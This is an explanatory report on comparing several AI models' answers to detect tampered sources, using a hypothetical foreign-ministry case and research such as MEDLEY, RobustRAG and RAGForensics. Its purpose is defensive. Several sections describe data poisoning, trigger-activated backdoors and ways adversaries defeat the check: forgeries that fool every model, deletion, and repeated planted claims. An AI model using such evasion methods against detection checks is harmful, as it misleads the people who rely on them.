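# Disagreement between AI models as a warning of tampered sources, and how adversaries defeat it

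## What the check is and which kinds of tampering it can see

A disagreement check compares the answers of several AI models, called a panel, to look for tampered information. An organisation that relies on AI advice puts the same question to each model. If the answers agree, it carries on as usual, but if they differ, someone examines the sources before anyone acts on the advice. The hope is that a tampered source will mislead only some of the panel. Whether that happens depends on where the false material enters and how many models it reaches.

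### How false material gets into an answer

The models here are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Builders train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely next time. The model learns grammar, facts and errors this way. The finished parameters don't record which web page a given claim came from. Builders usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of example answers and human ratings.

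Every model has a training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in March has no information about a coup in April. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a search engine or an internal archive when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so the documents influence its answers only while they are in its input.

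An adversary can therefore tamper in two ways. Read-time tampering means planting or altering a document that a model reads when it answers. It affects only the models that read the document, which an investigator can usually still find afterwards. Training-time tampering, or data poisoning, means planting material in a model's training data. It can affect everyone who uses the model until the builder retrains it, and the feed may contain nothing suspicious.

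Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies bad data and the victim trains on it with the victim's own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. The distinction matters for a panel because bad data on the open web can reach several builders at once, whereas a corrupted training run stays with one builder unless two panel members are adapted from the same base model.

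Some attacks plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Early triggers for language models were as crude as the letters "cf" in the middle of a sentence; later ones use the sentence's syntax. A well-made backdoor leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged, and Fendley and colleagues list this "clean performance" among the standard measures of an attack. A backdoored member of a panel will therefore keep agreeing with the others until a question contains the trigger, so even a year without a warning is poor evidence that no member has been tampered with. Other poisoned models need no trigger in the question. The attacker picks a subject in advance, such as every text that contains a particular name, and the trained model gives the planted answer whenever that subject comes up. This may be more dangerous for an organisation with predictable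 concerns, since the attacker does not have to get a special phrase in front of the model.

An attacker may need only 100 to 500 poisoned samples to compromise a model during training, whatever the size of the training set, according to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 journal article by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues that drew on 41 security studies. The attacks typically produced the output the attacker wanted in 60% or more of attempts. The article attributes this to repeated exposure. Over three to five passes through the data, a model encounters 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data surrounds them. This explanation fits fine-tuning and medical imaging better than web-scale training, which usually passes over most of its text about once. The experiments were also done in laboratories, on language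 models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the article warns against extending the result to models above 100 billion.

### What makes the answers split

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know whether a neighbouring state is mobilising its army. An analyst asks three models from different builders, A, B and C. Each reads a feed of twenty documents: news reports, railway notices, summaries of satellite images, and posts by people who live near the border. One is a forged notice calling up reservists in a frontier district. A and B say they find only a seasonal exercise, but C says mobilisation has begun.

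If tampering caused that split, it could have done so in two ways. The models may have had different material, either because only C's feed contained the notice or because only C's builder trained on falsified articles. Or all three models may have had the same false material, which affected C more easily than the others. The table shows what to expect when the attack works as the attacker intended.

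| Exposure | In the ministry's case | Split to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One model, at read time | Only C's feed contains the forged notice | C differs from A and B if the notice changes its answer |
| All models, at read time | All three feeds contain the notice | A split only if the notice moves some models and not others |
| One model, in training | Only C's builder collected falsified articles about the neighbour's army | C differs on the targeted subject; with a backdoor, only when the trigger is present |
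| All models, in training | All three builders collected the falsified articles | Usually none among current models; an older version may differ if its cutoff came before the falsification |

The ministry partly chooses which row applies to it by deciding how the models get their documents. If it assembles one feed and sends the same twenty documents to all three models, a split can only come from the models themselves, which makes it easier to interpret, but a forgery in the feed reaches all three. If each model searches for its own documents, a forgery may reach only one of them and stand out. However, the models will also split more often without any tampering, because they are answering from different evidence.

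A little arithmetic shows how much the common feed can cost. Say the forged notice changes each model's answer with probability *p*, independently of the other two, and that all three would otherwise have given the same correct answer. The panel splits unless the notice moves every model or none, so the chance of a split is

1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*).

A mediocre forgery, with *p* at 0.5, splits the panel 75% of the time. A good one, with *p* at 0.9, splits it only 27% of the time, and in 73% of cases all three models give the same wrong answer. If the good forgery had reached only C, the panel would have split 90% of the time. When the models share a feed, the check therefore works worst against the most convincing forgeries. These numbers are only an illustration, and assuming independence probably makes the check look more effective than it is. If the same features of a document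 persuade all three models, a good forgery will produce even fewer splits.

The last row of the table is the reason for adding old models to a panel. A temporal panel is one whose members have different training cutoffs, such as successive versions of one model. If somebody falsified an online archive last spring and every builder has since collected it, the current models may all repeat the falsehood, while a version from the previous winter was trained before it existed. The older version also lacks accurate information about anything that has happened since.

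Tampering by deletion doesn't fit neatly into any of the four rows. Fendley and colleagues point out that it has had little attention in the poisoning literature, nearly all of which covers text that attackers insert or substitute. Deletion also works at read time. If someone removes the only report of troop trains from a feed that three models share, the nineteen remaining documents are all genuine, and the models have nothing false to disagree about. They may well agree that there is no sign of mobilisation, which is correct on the evidence they have.

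### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers compared independent answers long before language models existed. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification and the system compares the outputs at agreed points. A bug in one version then shows up as a difference. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process that uses diversity requirements and isolation rules to keep the teams' work as independent as possible. But Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, concluded that any analysis of the method's reliability must include dependent errors.

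A ministry that buys three commercial models cannot require their builders to work in isolation. The models are only as independent as they happen to be, and their builders collect much of their text from the same web. The ministry's panel also shares a weakness with N-version programming, where all the teams work from one specification, so a mistake in it can reach every version without producing any difference between them. In the same way, tampering in the panel's common feed of twenty documents can reach all three models without making them disagree.

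In machine learning, *Query by Committee*, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, uses a related idea for a different purpose, which is to choose a learning system's next question when answers are hard to obtain. The method trains a committee of learners on the same examples, then picks a question on which half the committee answers yes and half answers no. In the simplest case, the game of high-low, a teacher holds a hidden number between 0 and 1 and says whether any number offered is above or below it. Each committee member holds a guess drawn at random from the interval that earlier answers have left open. Asking about a number between the guesses splits the committee, and the teacher's answer shrinks the interval.

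With a very large committee, the answer to a question that splits the members evenly rules out half the remaining possibilities. This provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. Random questions do much worse because, as the interval of remaining possibilities shrinks, more of them fall outside it and provide no information. In the two toy problems that Seung and colleagues analysed, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions when the committee chooses them, but only as an inverse power when they are chosen at random.

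This is a good argument for taking disagreement seriously, but it assumes that the teacher always tells the truth. If the teacher gave a false reply, it would join the examples that all the members share, every member would fit it, and the committee would not split there. A split in this setting shows only that the examples so far leave the question open. Similarly, a panel reading twenty genuine documents can split over mobilisation because the evidence is thin or points both ways. The panel's baseline disagreement is the rate at which its members differ when nobody has tampered with a source. Without some idea of that rate, the ministry cannot tell how strongly C's odd answer suggests tampering.

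### MEDLEY

The most explicit proposal to treat disagreement between models as a sign of poisoning appears to be MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), from Farhad Abtahi and colleagues at Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. It started as a response to ordinary ensembles rather than as a security tool. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025), in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, objected that these ensembles merge the outputs of several models into one answer and treat disagreement as noise. MEDLEY runs the models in parallel, compares their outputs, and shows the doctor the majority and minority views, each with a note on the model behind it.

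The worked example for MEDLEY is an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models suggest four different diagnoses, which are viral myocarditis, Familial Mediterranean Fever, an anxiety disorder and pericarditis. A system that must return one diagnosis would drop three of these. MEDLEY's report gives an inflammatory heart condition as the main shared theme and also includes Familial Mediterranean Fever, an inherited disease, so that the doctor can test for it.

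The team also built a demonstrator with more than 30 language models and ran it on twelve synthetic cases, where agreement ranged from 48% to 95%. A single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default, writes the synthesis of the others' answers, so an adversary who could influence that model might hide a disagreement that the panel had correctly produced.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the 2026 journal article, then proposed the check as a security measure. It describes eight attack scenarios and matches each with a panel of models. In the radiology scenario, a hospital keeps retraining a pneumonia detector on its own images, and an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to an archive of a million so that the detector misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. The panel consists of the current version,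 the two before it, and models from other vendors. If the older versions predate the poisoned images, they should still find the pneumonia that the current version misses. For a clinical language model, the panel is GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialist medical models, with no older versions. When the models disagree, a radiologist, or in the other scenarios someone who knows the work, has to decide whether the disagreement reflects a hard case, an improvement in the newer model, or poisoning.

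The preprint recommends this over an automatic alarm threshold, the level of disagreement at which a check fires. It argues that attackers can work around a fixed rule but will find it hard to disguise a systematic oddity from people who know the field. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The journal version relies more on statistics. A hospital would first record its own baseline disagreement (the article says that even expert radiologists differ on about 3–5% of cases) and then watch for suspicious departures from it, such as a sudden rise in one group of patients or a cluster in time that normal drift would not explain. Clinicians would learn to recognise these patterns instead of investigating every disagreement.

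The ministry is much worse off than the hospital in this respect. A radiology model reads many scans, so a pattern has time to emerge. The ministry asks about this mobilisation only once, or a few times in a week, and must judge the kind of single disagreement that the journal version tells clinicians to ignore.

The rule Abtahi and colleagues propose for reading a panel that mixes vendors and versions also has a problem. If one vendor's model departs from what the others agree on, they suspect a targeted vulnerability, which seems right. If the current models agree with each other but differ from the historical versions, they infer legitimate change. Falsified articles that reached all three of the ministry's builders after the older versions' cutoffs would produce that same pattern, and the rule would treat them as legitimate. The journal article relies on diversity, arguing that models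 with different architectures, training algorithms and data origins are unlikely to share identical weaknesses. Against this kind of tampering, only the difference in data origins would help. The preprint by Abtahi and colleagues states the limit more openly, acknowledging that poisoning that compromises all the members at once, for instance through training data that vendors share, would evade detection.

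The authors acknowledge that the eight scenarios are hypothetical and that none is based on a documented incident. The journal article labels every panel configuration "unvalidated" and leaves open how many alerts a panel would raise, how many would be false, and how to distinguish poisoning from ordinary drift. Its table of attacks and recommended defences mentions MEDLEY only once, as the secondary defence in the radiology scenario. For a poisoned vendor model, the scenario closest to the ministry's worry about a single builder, the table recommends tracking the model's provenance and then adversarial testing.

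The demonstrator offers no evidence about forged documents, because nobody poisoned its models and they worked without retrieval. Its builders also did not know what the 30-odd models had trained on, so they inferred it from release dates, parameter counts and countries of origin. Country of origin turned out to be a poor guide in one synthetic case, which involved Familial Mediterranean Fever. European models mentioned the disease 2.0 times each on average, and American models 5.6 times. A ministry that picks an American, a European and a Chinese model in the hope that they trained on different data is relying on the same kind of guess.

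Both versions of the security paper deal mainly with training-time tampering. Read-time tampering comes up briefly as "context poisoning", in which somebody alters the patient records or notes that an AI agent reads, and none of the eight panels addresses it. Neither version names a hospital, government or vendor that compares multiple models to detect tampering. The papers don't cover foreign ministries or intelligence services, which would have reasons to keep such a check quiet, so it is unknown whether any of them was running one in 2026.

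## Measuring disagreement and tracing it to a source

In the ministry's case, an analyst can easily see that C disagrees with A and B. An organisation that puts hundreds of questions a day to its panel needs software to notice the splits. The software sends every model the same question, reduces the answers to a form it can compare, scores how far they differ, and raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. Somebody then has to find the source responsible. Researchers have tested the scoring in some detail, but on ordinary mistakes, with no adversary involved. Research on finding planted documents does involve an adversary, but it mostly uses a single model.

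### Turning answers into a score

Even the first step needs care, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two runs. Turning the randomness down doesn't fully prevent this. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model grading the output of others changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it graded twice, even with the randomness set to zero. C may differ from A only because C's own answers vary between runs, so it is worth asking each model several times.

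Answers are easiest to compare when they come from a fixed list. The analyst could make each model choose between "mobilisation", "exercise", "nothing unusual" and "cannot tell", and then count the pairs of models whose choices differ. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the score is

*D* = (number of differing pairs) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

A and B choose "exercise" and C chooses "mobilisation", so two of the three pairs differ and *D* is 2/3. A panel of three can only score 0, 2/3 or 1, so the ministry can investigate either every split or only the cases where all three answers differ. With five models, a lone dissenter gives 0.4 and a three-to-two split gives 0.6, so the ministry can set a threshold between them. The right threshold depends on the panel's baseline disagreement. The ministry must also decide whether "cannot tell" counts as a difference, since it contradicts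 neither of the other answers.

Many questions have no fixed list of answers, and software then has to work out which free-text answers mean the same thing. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a standard method called semantic entropy. A second program, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, puts two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy of the clusters,

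*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*. Its inventors used it on repeated answers from a single model, but the arithmetic works for a panel too. If A and B describe the same autumn manoeuvres in different words, they form one cluster and C forms another, and *H* is 0.92 bits. Unanimity gives 0 and a three-way split gives 1.58. The weak point is the clustering program, which may well separate "no general mobilisation" from "a limited call-up in one district", although both could be true.

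Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid the all-or-nothing clusters by giving every pair of answers a similarity, which here can run from 0 to 1. They ask each model several times and compute

own = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the same model,

total = 1 − average similarity between this model's answers and the other models' answers,

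cross = total − own.

Suppose C answers "mobilisation" almost every time, so that its answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.35 to those of A and B. Then own is 0.05, total is 0.65 and cross is 0.60. If C's answers vary instead, with a similarity of 0.50 to each other and 0.45 to those of A and B, then own is 0.50, total is 0.55 and cross is 0.05. C differs from the panel about as much in both cases, but only the first involves a consistent answer that the others don't share.

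These scores all require at least two full sets of answers, or many answers from one model. Gorbett and Jana's own score, cross-model perplexity, requires one answer. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the software records what probability the second model gave to each word before reading it. (Strictly, these are fragments of words, called tokens.) For an answer *y* of *T* words to a question *x*,

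CMP = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ),

where *p* is the second model's probability. C's answer is "mobilisation has begun", and B gives its three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. They multiply to 0.008, and the inverse of the cube root is 5. B predicts C's words about as badly as if it had to pick from five equally likely words each time. Had B given "mobilisation" a probability of 0.54, the score would have been about 1.7. A companion score, cross-model entropy, measures how unsure the second model is at each position, whichever word the first model wrote there.

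Cross-model perplexity also depends on wording. If B would normally write "call-up", it gives "mobilisation" a low probability even when both models' answers state the same facts. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model whose parameters are public, but a ministry that rents a commercial model often gets only its text.

### How well the scores find ordinary errors

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama-3 (1 and 8 billion), Gemma-3 (270 million), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo-3 (7 billion). In each pair, one model answered a question and a second model, always at least as accurate on that benchmark, read the answer. The questions, up to 2,000 per benchmark, came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia, with and without a passage to read) and GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic problems).

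They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because AUROC needs no threshold, it is good for comparing scores, but the ministry can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over fifteen pairs, against 0.595 for the answering model's own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about its own words. The improvement comes from confident mistakes, where the answering model has low entropy but a second model with different training may give the wrong answer a very low probability. When the larger Llama scored OLMo's answers, average perplexity was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both were right, while OLMo's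 own entropy barely changed. The increase was much smaller when both models were wrong, so a forgery that fools every model would be harder to detect this way.

The ministry already collects a full answer from each model, so it could check whether the answers match without using the probabilities. Gorbett and Jana included this as a baseline, and it did better than their own scores in every row below. The means cover pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

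| Benchmark | Model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Do the two answers match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Perplexity takes less compute because the second model only reads and doesn't generate text. The second row is closest to the ministry's situation, because the models read a text before answering. In that row, perplexity did worse than the answering model's own entropy. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct hardly worked, with a mean of 0.52 on MMLU. Larger models may be better at this, but the result is a reason not to settle the split by asking B whether C is right.

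Gorbett and Jana also tested whether the second model has to be stronger. On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between the models had almost no correlation with AUROC (0.12, with a p-value of 0.71), and pairs six points apart did as well as a pair 47 points apart. They conclude that different training matters more than superior ability. Two results count against applying that conclusion to a ministry whose three models are about equally good. The two MMLU pairs with practically equal accuracy both had an AUROC of only 0.58, and on TriviaQA with a passage, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.63 with AUROC. The experiment supports the claim that a checker needn't be much stronger, but it is weaker evidence that equally good models can check each other.

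The wrong answers in this experiment were ordinary mistakes by small models, not the result of tampering. The experiment tested whether the scores ranked wrong answers above right ones, but the ministry's check has to rank tampered sources above sound ones.

Hamidieh and colleagues found similar gains with longer answers. They tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, translation and summarising, and had a larger model judge which answers were correct. For a fair comparison, they used ten answers from one model and two from each of the five. The total score had a higher mean AUROC than the model's own inconsistency on every task, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The total score also raised AUROC for larger commercial models on a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o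 and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamidieh and colleagues also measured how the error rate falls as a system declines to answer its most doubtful questions. By that measure, the cross score alone did worse than the model's own inconsistency on seven of the ten tasks. A model's inconsistency is therefore useful evidence of ordinary errors, and the ministry shouldn't subtract it. It is unclear whether this holds for tampering, because a convincing forgery might well make a model more consistent.

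Cross-model disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models usually gave the same correct answers. Disagreement is unusual on such tasks and suggests an error, because the models' answers tend to differ only when some are wrong. In summarising, many different texts are acceptable, so the models routinely differ even when none of them is wrong. The ministry would therefore do better to ask "Has the neighbour called up reservists in the frontier district?" than "What is the neighbour's army doing?"

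Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems use language models to translate programs written for the Oracle database system into programs for PostgreSQL. One incorrect translation passed their system's checks. They found the error only because they had also tried a second, cheaper model, which translated the same code differently, and reading both versions showed them that the original was wrong. They conclude that disagreement is a strong reason to look more closely, while agreement is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and tendencies.

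This is a single case, so it doesn't establish a detection rate. In the latest full run, the system accepted 114 of 216 program units, and when the team compared the accepted units with the real Oracle database, 25 were wrong or impossible to verify. The team could use that database to settle disagreements independently, but the ministry has no comparably easy way to check information about a neighbour's army.

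### From a split to a document

If the three models share one feed and the alarm has gone off with *D* at 2/3, an easy follow-up is to ask the question again with no documents. If C's answer is still "mobilisation", the cause probably lies in its training. If the answer changes to "cannot tell", which is likely for an event after C's training cutoff, something in the feed produced the original answer. That could be a misleading document, but it could also be a trigger in one of the twenty documents that activated a backdoor in C.

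If the models searched for their own documents, the analyst should first swap them, giving C's twenty documents to A and B and A's to C. If A and B now answer "mobilisation" and C no longer does, the documents explain the split. If C still answers "mobilisation", the difference lies in the model.

To find the document, the analyst asks C the question twenty more times, leaving out a different document each time. C still answers "mobilisation" in nineteen of these runs. When document 14, the call-up notice, is left out, C answers "exercise", so the three models agree and *D* falls to 0.

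Random variation in a model's answers can make this test point to the wrong source. If C answers "mobilisation" on only 90% of runs even with the notice in the feed, there is an 86% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁹) that at least one of the nineteen other removals will seem to end the split. The remedy is to repeat any removal that changed the answer.

A more serious problem is that removal identifies the document C's answer depends on, and that document may be genuine. If the army really were mobilising and the notice were the one authentic leak in the feed, removing it would end the disagreement in the same way. An analyst who took the restored agreement as confirmation that the notice was fake would throw out the only correct report. The analyst still needs to check the notice against something outside the feed, such as the records of the office that supposedly issued it.

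The analyst can also split the feed by type of source and run every model on each part. The results form a grid, shown here with invented answers.

| Model | No documents | Notices | News and satellite summaries | Residents' posts | Full feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cannot tell | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise |
| B | Cannot tell | Exercise | Exercise | Cannot tell | Exercise |
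| C | Cannot tell | Mobilisation | Exercise | Cannot tell | Mobilisation |

C answers "mobilisation" only when it reads the notices, so the analyst can start the search there. If C gave that answer in every column, the analyst would suspect the model. If all three models gave the same answer in one column and nowhere else, the analyst would suspect the sources in that column.

That last pattern makes the grid useful even when the models agree. Suppose a forgery persuades all three models, and they all answer "mobilisation" after reading the full feed. Comparing their answers reveals no problem, but the grid shows that the answer rests entirely on the notices. The grid could often raise false alarms, though, because railway notices and satellite images cover different things, so their columns will differ even when both sources are honest. No published experiment appears to have tested such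 a grid on tampered feeds.

### When several documents repeat the claim

An adversary who expects this search can plant the claim more than once. Suppose documents 9, 14 and 17 are all forgeries that report the call-up: a news item, the notice itself, and a post by a supposed resident. Whichever document the analyst removes, at least two forgeries remain, and C answers "mobilisation" all twenty times. Because no single removal changes the answer, the analyst could easily conclude that it rests on broad evidence. Removing each pair in turn takes 190 runs and also fails. Removing each group of three would work, but it takes 1,140 runs, and the analyst doesn't know that three is the right number.

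It is better to reverse the test and give C one document at a time. This takes twenty runs, and documents 9, 14 and 17 each produce "mobilisation" on their own. But the analyst misses any evidence that is meaningful only in combination, such as a timetable change that means little until someone compares it with a satellite image of the same station.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence on this idea for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. Their defence, RobustRAG, has one model answer the question separately from each passage, and the software then combines the answers. In effect the passages form the panel, and a planted passage can corrupt only the answer that comes from it.

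For multiple-choice questions the software takes a majority vote, and the result is safe when the winner's lead among the genuine documents exceeds the number of planted ones. This guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the method, the model and the question. Suppose the adversary plants two of the twenty documents in the ministry's feed. Of the eighteen genuine ones, nine lead to "exercise", two to "mobilisation" and seven to no answer. Whatever the planted documents contain, they can raise "mobilisation" only to four votes, so "exercise" wins. But if only two of the genuine documents bear on the question, and both lead to "exercise", the guarantee no longer holds because the two planted documents can force a tie.

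Free-text answers must be counted differently. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, drops the rare ones, and has the model answer again using only the keywords that remain. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of ten substantive answers, so a single planted passage cannot introduce a name. If only five passages yield an answer, one appearance is enough. A second version adds up the model's word-by-word probabilities across the passages, and each passage can add at most 1 to the sum.

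The tests used samples of 100 questions per question-answering benchmark, with ten passages from Google Search for each question, one of them planted. On multiple-choice questions about current events, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 69–71% of questions, depending on the model. For short free-text answers, the guarantee covered 31–38% of current-events questions and 26–36% of a set of real search queries. Without an attack, accuracy was usually close to the ordinary method's, but it fell by seven points in one configuration.

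Xiang and colleagues also ran two real attacks on the short-answer questions, one planting false information and the other planting instructions for the model to follow. The attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time against an undefended system, but never more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG. The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows and reaches zero when five of the ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues regard small numbers as realistic for web search, where an adversary is unlikely to control most of the top results. This assumption is less reassuring for an obscure frontier district with only three or four genuine reports.

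These experiments apply to the ministry better than the work on ordinary errors, since they involve planted documents and an adversary who knows about the defence. But they measure whether the final answer stays correct, not whether the system detects the attack. To get a warning, the analyst would have to keep the separate answers and check which are in the minority. Later work has tried to recover some of the lost combinations. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for instance, draws several overlapping sets of three from the eight retrieved texts and combines the results.

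### Tracing an answer that is known to be wrong

Other researchers start after the damage, when a user has already reported a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the task as finding a set of documents whose removal stops the wrong answer from recurring. Formally, they look for a set *P* that minimises

(1/*m*) Σ 1[answer to *q*ᵢ without *P* = *t*ᵢ],

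where *q*₁ to *q*ₘ are the reported questions, *t*ᵢ is the wrong answer to *q*ᵢ, and the bracket counts as 1 if that answer comes back and 0 otherwise. Deleting the whole archive would often satisfy this, so a useful method must also spare the genuine documents.

Their system, RAGForensics, retrieves the documents most relevant to the reported question and asks a language model, separately for each one, whether the text leads to the reported answer. It deletes those that do, retrieves replacements from the archive, and repeats the check until it has a full set of documents that pass. Planting several copies of one claim doesn't defeat it, because it judges each document alone and also checks the replacements. Zhang and colleagues report that it works against three published attacks on three datasets and against two further attacks that they designed to evade it.

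RAGForensics starts from an answer known to be wrong, but when the models split, the ministry has two answers and doesn't know which one is wrong. RAGForensics also instructs the judging model to ignore its background knowledge, so the model checks whether a document supports the answer, not whether the document is false. If the analyst wrongly reported "exercise" as the error, the system would presumably flag the genuine reports of the exercise. It makes more sense to trace both answers, compare the two lists of documents, and let a person decide which answer is wrong.

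A forgery may also be a single changed word in an authentic document, such as the name of a district. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a wrong answer first to a passage and then to the characters in it that caused the error. The system doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but it does need a record of the question, the answer and the retrieved texts. An organisation that wants to trace errors later must save exactly what each model read, since a web page may change in the meantime.

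Training-time tampering is much harder to trace from outside. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), a paper about retrieval, cites a 2022 method by Shan and colleagues for tracing a neural network's errors to poisoned training data. Zhang and colleagues note that such methods rely on the model's parameters, or on gradients, which describe how its error changes as the parameters change. A ministry that rents its models has no access to the parameters, gradients or training data. If C gives the suspect answer without being given any documents, the ministry can do little more than tell C's builder and stop relying on C for that subject.

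### The cost in model calls

The number of calls is a rough guide to cost, but each call costs more when the input includes more documents, so the table also counts how many documents the models read in total. It assumes three models, twenty documents and one run of each test.

| Procedure | Model calls | Documents read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check, whole panel | 3 | 60 |
| Same question with no documents, whole panel | 3 | 0 |
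| Removing one document at a time, C only | 20 | 380 |
| Removing every pair of documents, C only | 190 | 3,420 |
| Each document alone, C only | 20 | 20 |
| Three further columns of the grid, whole panel | 9 | 60 |
| RobustRAG with keywords, one model | 21 | 20 |
| RAGForensics, one reported answer | At least 20 | At least 20 |

Reading each document alone takes as many calls as removing them one by one, but only a nineteenth of the reading, and it also handles repeated claims. RobustRAG's 21 calls likewise take less time than 21 ordinary calls would. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the ordinary method, because each call handled one passage instead of ten.

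The check triples the cost of every question, while the search adds cost only after an alarm. Suppose the ministry asks 1,000 questions a day and follows each alarm with the three calls without documents and the twenty removals. The check alone takes 3,000 calls a day. If 5% of questions raise an alarm, the searches add 1,150 calls. If 30% do, they add 6,900, and somebody has to read 300 sets of results.

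## Comparing models trained up to different dates

If C gives a suspect answer without reading any documents, the ministry cannot check the training data behind it, but may be able to compare the answer with one from an earlier version of C. As in any temporal panel, the earlier version's answers can serve as a reference if its training cutoff came before the planting.

This method suits background facts better than the mobilisation question itself, which is too recent. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the neighbour's army holds an exercise in the frontier district every autumn. It never has, but over the past year somebody has inserted a false history of autumn exercises into online encyclopaedias and local news archives. The current version of C was trained on those pages and answers that the exercises are routine, which makes the troop trains look harmless. The version from a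 year earlier answers that the army exercises elsewhere.

### Separating tampering from ordinary change

One changed answer is weak evidence of tampering, because versions differ for many innocent reasons. The newer version may have learned a correction or lost a fact, or its builder may have fine-tuned it to decline more questions. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.62 on events up to September 2023. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023 and declined to answer 29% of those questions, though nothing suggests tampering in either model.

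The remedy is to measure how much the answers changed on similar subjects over the same period and subtract that from the change on the suspect subject. Economists call this difference in differences. The analyst writes 40 questions about exercises in the frontier district, all concerning years before the older version's cutoff, and 40 more about each of five other districts. The analyst should fix these lists before seeing any answers. Both versions then answer every question five times without retrieval, and the analyst takes each version's most common answer and counts the questions on which the two versions contradict each other. The analyst counts changes to or from "cannot tell" separately, since they may reflect only a different readiness to answer. The numbers below are invented.

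| Subject | Questions | Contradictions between versions | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier district | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| District 1 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| District 2 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| District 3 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| District 4 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| District 5 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Five comparison districts together | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The excess shift is 35% − 10% = 25 percentage points. Ordinary change would account for about four of the fourteen contradictions, leaving ten unexplained.

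If each answer changed independently with a probability of 10%, fourteen or more of the 40 answers would change about once in 50,000 trials. That figure greatly overstates the strength of the evidence, because answers about one district tend to change together when a single new source covers several of them. A more cautious calculation uses only the rank of the shift. If the frontier district were no different from the other five, it would still have the largest shift one time in six. With nineteen comparison districts, that chance would fall to one in twenty, so it is worth adding more districts as well as more questions about each.

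The direction of the changes is also informative. If twelve of the fourteen new answers describe the exercises as routine, that looks more like a campaign than random variation. But genuine news can also push answers in one direction, for example if a journalist found old records of exercises that the army had kept secret. The excess shows that something about this subject changed between the two cutoffs, but the analyst still has to find out what.

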